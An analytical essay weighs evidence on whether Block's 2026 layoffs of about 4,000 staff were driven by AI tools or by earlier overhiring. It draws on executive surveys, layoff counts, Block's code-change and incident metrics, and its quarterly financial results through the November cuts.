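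This survey supports the critics who say Block cut jobs too early more than those who say AI had nothing to do with it. The executives said they were cutting jobs because of AI, although the gains had yet to arrive. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that companies which say they expect AI to cover the work are "just hoping", and that they make the claim because they think investors want to hear it. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports that Davenport and Srinivasan later warned employers not to base staffing decisions on unproven potential.

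The other survey that critics cited seems to show the opposite. In *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys, so executives had little reason to shape their answers to impress investors. More than 90% said AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years. Among American executives, 89% said this, and the average effect they reported was a 0.09% fall in employment.

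In one survey, 60% of executives said they had cut jobs in anticipation of AI, while in another, fewer than 10% reported any effect of AI on jobs. The wording may explain part of the gap. An executive who lays people off because of what AI might do next year could reasonably say that AI itself has had no effect so far. The samples also differ. Yotzov and colleagues tried to represent firms of all sizes and industries, including many with little use for AI, while executives who answer a survey about AI strategy may work for companies that are unusually keen on it. So the 60% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all companies that have made such cuts.

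The paper is good evidence that AI had changed employment at few firms by the end of 2025, but weak evidence about Block. The American executives answered in November, before the improvement in AI tools that Dorsey says changed his mind. The averages also understate cuts as large as his, because executives chose from five answers and the researchers scored every fall of more than 5% as 7.5%. A company that cut 41% of its staff would count the same as one that cut 6%.

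The executives' forecasts show how unusual Block was. US executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 1.2% over the next three years. British executives who expected a reduction thought about two thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people. Block planned to cut 41% of its workforce in about four months, almost entirely through layoffs. Critics can fairly ask why AI would have affected Block so much more than other firms, though a few firms will always be far from the average.

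### Why national totals are a poor guide to Block

On 27 February, the day after Block's announcement, Goldman Sachs called fears of an imminent AI jobs apocalypse "excessive". Its economists estimated that industries affected by AI were reducing US payroll growth by 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month, The Star reported.

An estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month comes to 60,000 to 120,000 a year. Even if AI was the reason for all 4,000 of Block's job cuts, and all of them were in the United States, Block would account for only 3% to 7% of the year's total. The estimate is therefore compatible with Dorsey's explanation being entirely true or entirely false, since other companies could easily make up the difference if AI caused none of Block's cuts.

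Block cut 4,000 jobs, less than 0.3% of the number Americans lose in a month. National statistics such as unemployment and productivity would therefore look almost the same whether or not AI caused the cuts.

Goldman Sachs has also changed its estimate several times:

- In January it predicted that employment in the most exposed industries would fall by at least 20,000 a month in 2026, partly offset by gains elsewhere, according to the think tank AEI.
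- In April, Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) put the net loss over the past year at about 16,000 jobs a month. Fortune (2026) reported that AI had eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month and created about 9,000.
- In mid-2026 Joseph Briggs, one of the bank's economists, put the loss at 10,000 to 15,000 a month, the Miami Herald reported.

These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The January figure is a forecast for certain industries, while the April figure subtracts the jobs AI created and covers a year that was mostly over by February. But the figure available to critics that week was at the low end of the bank's estimates.

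### What changed after February

Anton Korinek thinks AI advanced rapidly in the months before the layoffs, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of this evidence. He told Angelo that AI's effects on the job market in 2025 were "still quite ambiguous". The surveys and layoff counts that critics used mostly described 2025, so they could be accurate but out of date by the time Dorsey made his decision.

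Korinek also thought that competition could spread the cuts. Suppose two payments companies each spend $100 million a year on staff. One uses AI to cut this to $70 million and lowers its fees. The other starts losing customers, so it lays people off too, even though its own AI tools are not very good. If the second company blames AI, it is partly right, because AI led to the lower fees that forced it to act, but AI isn't doing the work of the people who were laid off. If layoffs spread this way, AI would have real effects on jobs, but the number of doubtful claims about it would also grow.

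Companies began to blame AI more often. This table combines Challenger's figures from three reports. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives the total cuts up to November. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives both the total cuts and those blamed on AI up to July. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives the AI figures for November and the year to date. The August to October row comes from subtraction, so it would be slightly off if Challenger has revised its earlier counts.

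| Period | Announced US job cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | about 1.2 million | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January–July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

In January, Oxford Economics said that companies cited traditional reasons for job cuts far more often than AI. But by March, AI was the most common reason, with 15,341 cuts, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. In November, AI was close behind market and economic conditions, which accounted for a third of the cuts.

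The rise in AI's share of job cuts exaggerates the growth in cuts blamed on AI. Employers blamed AI for 2.6 times as many cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, but AI's share of all cuts more than quadrupled because total cuts fell by 41%. More than half of that fall came from government, which had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025.

The swings within the year are also hard to explain by changes in what AI can do, since the tools did not get worse in August and then improve in November. A few large announcements can greatly change the monthly figures, and some are for cuts planned years ahead. CFi.CN gives the example of Procter & Gamble, which plans to use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so most of the affected workers presumably still have their jobs.

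Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that, according to Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, the companies citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products, "not just technology companies". That fits Dorsey's prediction that others would follow. It is weaker support for Korinek's point about competition, since a maker of consumer products doesn't lose customers when a payments company lowers its fees. Financial technology companies, which are more relevant to that point, announced 15,034 cuts for all reasons in the first 11 months of 2026, up 254% on a year earlier. Even without Block's 4,000, the total would have more than doubled.

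The count probably includes Dorsey's statement, so it isn't independent evidence for his explanation. CFi.CN names Block among the companies that blamed AI for large layoffs this year.

### Do companies that use more AI cut more jobs?

A better test would be to check whether AI could do much of the work at companies that blamed it for layoffs, or whether those companies had overhired in the years before. None of the newer studies described here does quite that, but several compare companies or occupations by how much AI affects them.

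Rogelberg reports that the Yale Budget Lab saw no significant change up to March 2026 in the mix of occupations, or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed. By August the lab had found that layoffs in the information sector, which includes technology and media, had been rising since December 2025, according to The Irish Times. Dorsey says AI tools improved that month, but the lab could not link the rise directly to AI. It also found little difference in wages, job growth or hiring between AI-exposed work and other work. In October Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that her firm was still not seeing AI replace workers on a large scale.

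*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), a study from November, suggests that some earlier research may have measured the wrong thing. It compares firms by how much of their work AI agents could do, and separately by older measures of how much their jobs overlap with AI. Exposure to agents was clearly related to changes in firms' job postings over the following six and nine months. The older measures generally were not, once the study accounted for other differences between firms. This matters for Block, whose main tool is an agent. But firms can change how many jobs they advertise without laying anyone off, and the study doesn't test the reasons they give for layoffs.

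Other studies have found that heavy users of AI employ more people. The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* reports that companies which adopted AI intensively increased their workforce by 10%, and treats this as proof that chief executives are falsely blaming AI. The increase doesn't prove that, because growing companies may have more money to spend on AI, and an average increase can include companies that made deep cuts. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) also found that the technology companies using AI most were larger on average, but its data end in 2025, and it acknowledges that layoffs may come later.

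Layoffs are so common at large companies that many will coincide with the adoption of AI by chance. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, as Angelo (2026) reported in May. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, many of them regardless of how much AI they used, and those that made cuts did not get better returns. A business researcher suggested in Fortune (2026) in August that this may be because layoffs in the name of AI turn the remaining staff against the technology.

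### From other companies to Block

This evidence gives some reason to doubt any company that blames AI for layoffs, including Block, but how much depends on how closely Block resembles the others. Block had built its own AI agent and used it for about 18 months, which few of the companies in these surveys are likely to have done. But it had also more than tripled its workforce in three years, which makes overhiring a likelier explanation than it would be at other companies.

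An example with invented numbers shows how these facts pull in opposite directions. Suppose 100 companies blame AI for layoffs, and AI was the main reason at only 30 of them:

| | AI was the main reason | Something else was |
|---|---|---|
| All companies that blame AI | 30 | 70 |
| Those that had long used their own AI agent | 15 | 6 |
| Those that had also tripled their staff in the pandemic | 5 | 5 |

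If we know only that a company blames AI for layoffs, we should put the chance that it is right at 30%. If we learn that it had long used its own AI agent, the chance rises to 15 in 21, or about 71%. If we then learn that it had also tripled its staff, the chance drops to 50%.

No survey has collected the real numbers, and they could be very different. But critics who cite only the first row leave out Block's tools, while defenders who cite only the second leave out its hiring.

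## What happened at Block after the cuts?

Critics who thought Block had cut jobs before AI could do the work had reason to expect trouble, such as outages, late products or managers hiring people back. Those who thought Block was overstaffed had reason to expect it to keep running as before at lower cost. Dorsey also expected it to keep running, because AI would help the remaining staff do the work. Block's record from March to December is therefore a fair test of whether the cuts were premature, but not of whether AI or overhiring made them possible.

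### Rehiring and mistakes

On 19 March, Miller (2026) reported in *Rehiring Amid Workforce Reductions* that at least four dismissed employees had returned. Chane Rennie, who leads creative strategy, came back a week after announcing the layoff on LinkedIn. Block had dismissed Andrew Harvard, a design engineer, by accident. Miller attributed the returns largely to colleagues who argued for them.

Four people are about 0.1% of those laid off. Errors like these are likely when a small group plans more than 4,000 layoffs in under three weeks, whether the jobs were surplus or AI had taken them over. If the cuts were premature, we would expect Block to do something larger, such as rebuild a whole team or advertise the jobs that AI was supposed to cover.

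On the Sequoia podcast in April, Dorsey admitted that he and his team had made mistakes, although they had kept a buffer of extra staff. A buffer helps if a company has underestimated how many people it needs, but is less useful if it has dismissed the wrong people. If the only engineer who understands Square's sales-tax code has left, ten spare engineers on other teams can't immediately take over. So we can't tell from Dorsey's admission whether 6,000 people were too few.

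### From productivity to management

In February, Block's main evidence for the layoffs was that its engineers were shipping more code. Dorsey and Sequoia's Roelof Botha then wrote an essay, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, that gave AI's ability to replace layers of management as the main reason. Dorsey made the same argument on the podcast. It was still in circulation on 5 December, when *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), an article on the Spanish news site Qué!, reported that his reason for the layoffs was that the chain of command slowed information.

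Dorsey's February note had already mentioned "smaller and flatter teams", so he did not invent this reason afterwards. But the change of emphasis makes the figures for engineers less relevant, because an engineer can ship twice as much code whether the company has five layers of management or two.

It also makes Dorsey's argument more like his critics'. Companies removed layers of management long before they had AI, and Block did so in March 2025, when it cut 80 managers and Dorsey said he was not replacing people with AI. Anyone who thought Block was bloated might have recommended cutting more management. Dorsey's argument differs from his critics' only if an AI system now does the managers' work, and in the spring he was still calling part of that system a research bet.

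### What the engineers shipped

In May, Dorsey gave shareholders much stronger figures than Ahuja had offered in February. In a letter attached to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), he made three claims about the company's code:

- By mid-April, production code changes per engineer were up more than 2.5 times since January.
- Incidents after a code change were over 70% less frequent in the first quarter than a year earlier, and over 40% less frequent than in the previous quarter.
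- By early April, an AI tool called Builderbot was making 15% of code changes almost autonomously, with people stepping in only to approve the release.

The first figure, 2.5 times, is more than enough to make up for a 41% cut, at least for engineers. The 40% rise that Ahuja reported in February was too small to do that.

Overstaffing alone probably can't explain the increase either. If Block dismissed 41% of its engineers and none of them had been shipping code, the average number of changes per engineer would rise to 1.7 times its old level without anyone working faster. To reach 2.5 times, the remaining engineers would also have to make about 1.5 times as many changes as before. The layoffs could account for the whole increase only if Block had dismissed 60% of its engineers and none of them had been shipping code.

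This is the best evidence since February that the tools made a difference, but it depends on what counts as a change. An engineer might ship one large change a week, with one in ten causing an incident. If she splits each change into three smaller ones, she ships three times as many changes. She still causes one incident every ten weeks, but her incident rate falls by two thirds, to one in 30 changes. Both of Block's measures would improve, although she has built nothing more and customers see just as many faults. AI tools that write and review code in small pieces could easily encourage this kind of splitting.

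Some of the drop in incidents also came from work Block did before the layoffs. Its two comparisons together imply that the incident rate fell by about half between the first and fourth quarters of 2025. Block credits both AI and a broader focus on reliability. But it also reported that the rate kept improving in the two months after the cuts, which is evidence against the expectation that a much smaller team would immediately cause more incidents.

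Ahuja's 40% covered the period from September to February, while the much larger increase came between January and mid-April. If the two measures are comparable, most of the improvement came after December, when Dorsey says the tools changed, which fits his account. But most of it also came after he had decided on the February layoffs, as critics who call the cuts anticipatory would expect.

In August, Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported that AI agents had helped write and review nearly all production code changes in June. "Helped" could mean that an agent wrote the whole change or suggested one line. The figure shows how widely Block's engineers used the tools, but not how much more they got done.

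By November, Block's product development spending was in the news. *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reported that this spending fell 11% year over year in the third quarter, to $636 million, while gross profit rose. The article concludes that AI and automation are doing the work of the staff who left, but the figures would look the same if that work had never been needed.

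An 11% fall is also small for a company that cut 41% of its workforce. Block may have cut its product teams less than other teams, or given large raises to those who stayed, like the one it offered the data scientist Naoko Takeda. AI tools also cost money, and in the first quarter higher software and cloud costs offset part of what Block saved on product staff.

### The results for three quarters

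Block's results in 2026 were better than it had forecast. In this table, the figures for the first two quarters come from Block's shareholder letters. The third-quarter figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) and 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the November shareholder letter. Growth is year over year.

| 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
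| Gross profit | $2.91 billion | $3.17 billion | $3.24 billion |
| Growth in gross profit | 27% | 25% | 22% |
| Growth at Cash App | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| Growth at Square | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| Adjusted operating income | $728 million | $864 million | $923 million |
| Growth in adjusted operating income | 56% | 57% | 92% |
| Growth in losses on loans and payments | 195% | 99% | 66% |

The 92% rise in adjusted operating income in the third quarter is so large partly because the figure had dipped to $480 million in the same quarter of 2025.

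Block raised its gross profit forecast for the year three times, from $12.20 billion in February to $12.63 billion by November, which would be growth of 22%. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) attributes the strong third quarter to Cash App and steady consumer spending. If Block still has about 6,000 employees, it is on course to pass Ahuja's target of $2 million in gross profit per employee.

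Lending remained the main source of growth in gross profit. Financial Solutions, only a rough measure of lending, supplied 70% of that growth in the first quarter and 62% in the second, compared with 61% in 2025. Block's consumer lending, including instalment credit, grew 82% in the first quarter, 59% in the second and 40% in the third.

Block's gross profit leaves out losses on loans and payments, which reached $601.7 million in the third quarter, about $240 million more than a year earlier. Subtracting these losses in both years lowers gross profit growth from 22% to about 15%. Adjusted operating income already accounts for them, so it is better evidence that Block was doing well.

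AI may have helped Block decide whom to lend to, and so helped its lending grow, but that would not show that AI replaced the thousands of people Block laid off. Dorsey wrote in August that Block had used machine learning for loans and fraud detection for over fifteen years.

The rest of the business did better in 2026 than in 2025, when Square's slowing growth fit poorly with Dorsey's explanation. Square's growth rate doubled from 7% in the last quarter of 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026, which is closer to what he would have predicted. However, Block attributed the faster growth mostly to new customers, field sales and simpler pricing. It had enlarged its field sales team again in the first quarter, so part of the improvement seems to have come from hiring.

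### Why both sides could expect higher profits

Suppose two companies each make $15 million in gross profit and spend $10 million a year on 100 employees. Each lays off 40 people, which saves $4 million. The 40 had very little to do at one company, while at the other they were busy but AI now does their work for $500,000 a year. Profit rises from $5 million to $9 million at the overstaffed company and to $8.5 million at the one using AI. An outsider couldn't tell from their profits alone which company had needed AI.

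Good results therefore don't refute Slaughter or Gunn, who thought that Block had too many people all along. They are stronger evidence against critics who thought the company was cutting too early, although any damage could still take time to show.

One difference between the two companies is their spending on AI, and Block did report higher software and cloud costs. That fits Dorsey's account a little better than pure overstaffing, but it is weak evidence because a company can spend heavily on AI tools that do little.

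Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports that Block now estimates the layoffs save $800 million to $900 million a year, and that its restructuring charges were $495 million up to September. The charges were close to the top of the range Block gave in February, and the savings would cover them in about seven months.

Spread evenly over the year, the savings come to between $200 million and $225 million a quarter. Adjusted operating income rose by $443 million in the third quarter, so the layoffs explain about half of the increase. 24/7 Wall St. attributes almost all of the increase to lending, which can't be right if Block's savings estimate is correct. But even without the savings, adjusted operating income would have risen by nearly 50%.

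The savings are also smaller than the $1.4 billion a year that Malik's figures suggested. Block's estimate works out at roughly $200,000 per job, rather than $340,000. It may be lower because Block subtracted the cost of raises, new hires and AI, or because the people who left earned less than average. Even if all 4,200 jobs were unnecessary, their cost would explain only about a third of the gap between Block's and PayPal's 2025 operating income, rather than over half.

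Block's unadjusted accounts show an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter, after $852 million of charges that combined the cost of the layoffs with money set aside for legal cases. The loss therefore isn't a sign that the layoffs failed. Legal costs also made up most of the $435 million of special charges in the third quarter. In November, Block agreed in principle to pay about $442.5 million to settle a class action, according to secwatch.observer's *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action* (2026). The case was brought by people who had bought Block's shares between February 2020 and August 2024, a period that ended a year and a half before the layoffs.

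### How Block's leaders looked back

By August, Dorsey was recommending his approach to other businesses. He said Block was developing and shipping products faster despite the cuts, and that others could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Nearly six months after the reorganisation, Ahuja told analysts that "we're moving faster" and that profit margins were wider (Block, 2026).

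In his August letter to shareholders, Dorsey wrote that the results reflected "years of that compounding", referring to Block's long history of building its own hardware and AI. If the growth came from years of investment, Block would probably have achieved much of it with 10,000 employees too.

He also wrote that Block began building goose in early 2024. This supports Ahuja's claim that the layoffs followed a "two-year journey", at least in developing the tools, but it doesn't show that anyone was already planning for a company of 6,000 people.

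In October, Ahuja said that AI agents could start appearing on organisation charts and that "we're headed into a new frontier" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). An agent on a chart would at least give outsiders something specific to ask about, such as what work it does and who used to do it.

Block has since launched Builderlab, a platform that offers other companies the tools it developed for people and AI agents to work together, according to 商傳媒. Dorsey said Block had built the tools because it needed them, and that the opportunity outside the company was far larger than Block itself. Owen Jennings, Block's business lead, said the fourth quarter would be the first in which the company earned revenue directly from AI tools, 品傳媒 reported. Block's growth up to September therefore did not come from selling AI tools.

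Builderlab gives Dorsey a new reason to say that AI made the layoffs possible, because Block's own example now helps sell its product. His statements since the summer therefore deserve more suspicion than those he made in February. But his account of Block will look more plausible if other payments companies adopt the tools and find that they can manage with far fewer people, because he can't control that evidence.

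### The cuts of 4 November

On 4 November, the day after it published its third-quarter results, Block told more employees that they were losing their jobs. Business Insider first reported the cuts after seeing an internal message, according to Baller Alert. They affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations across Cash App and Square. Block declined to comment, and the number of people affected is not public.

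In February, Dorsey defended making one very large cut by warning that repeated rounds of layoffs are harmful. Eight months later, the remaining employees were going through another round. Either he had come to think repeated rounds were less harmful than he had said, or he had misjudged how many people Block would need.

The internal message referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" so that employees could concentrate on more complex work. It did not mention AI by name, though "better tools" could easily include it. It also described changes to responsibilities and reporting lines.

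These cuts fit Dorsey's belief in AI better than his promise of a single round. In February, Ahuja said some of Block's automation was at an early stage. If Block kept people whose work AI couldn't yet do, improvements in the tools would have let it cut more jobs later. This is plausible in customer and risk operations, which handle many repetitive cases. Their workload should have been rising, since Block was lending 40% more than a year earlier. Cutting staff while the work increases suggests either that each remaining person can handle more of it or that Block will accept slower service and more mistakes.

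Overhiring before 2023 explains the new cuts less well. In February, Block's leaders had asked for the minimum number of people the company needed, which should have removed most of the remaining surplus. But they did it quickly and added a buffer, so they may have left some teams larger than necessary. The new cuts also suggest that Block had not cut too many people from these teams in February. If it had been desperately short of support staff, it would have been unlikely to dismiss more of them, although it could still have been short of people elsewhere.

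Block also had a financial reason to keep cutting. It had just told investors to expect gross profit to grow by at least 15% in 2027 and adjusted operating income by 30%, to $4.58 billion. If gross profit grows by exactly 15%, running costs can rise by only about 9% for Block to meet its income target. Holding down staff numbers would help limit those costs, whether or not AI could do the work.

In February, Block announced its layoffs with its results and credited its AI tools. This time it told the staff affected and declined to comment to the press, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to impress investors. That is some evidence against the view that Dorsey cites AI whenever he cuts jobs, though publicity would also have reminded people of what he had said about repeated rounds of layoffs.

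Block's shares rose 15.3% that day, to $87.63, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026). That price was about 38% higher than on the day after the February announcement. Investors may have been reacting to the new results and higher forecasts, and SmartArena warns against attributing the rise to any single event.

US employees would get at least seven weeks' severance, plus a week for each year of service. Those who signed an agreement could also receive pay for 90 days without working. The seven weeks and the 90 days add up to about 20 weeks' pay, the same as the basic severance in February. Block would pay for three months of health cover, down from six in February.
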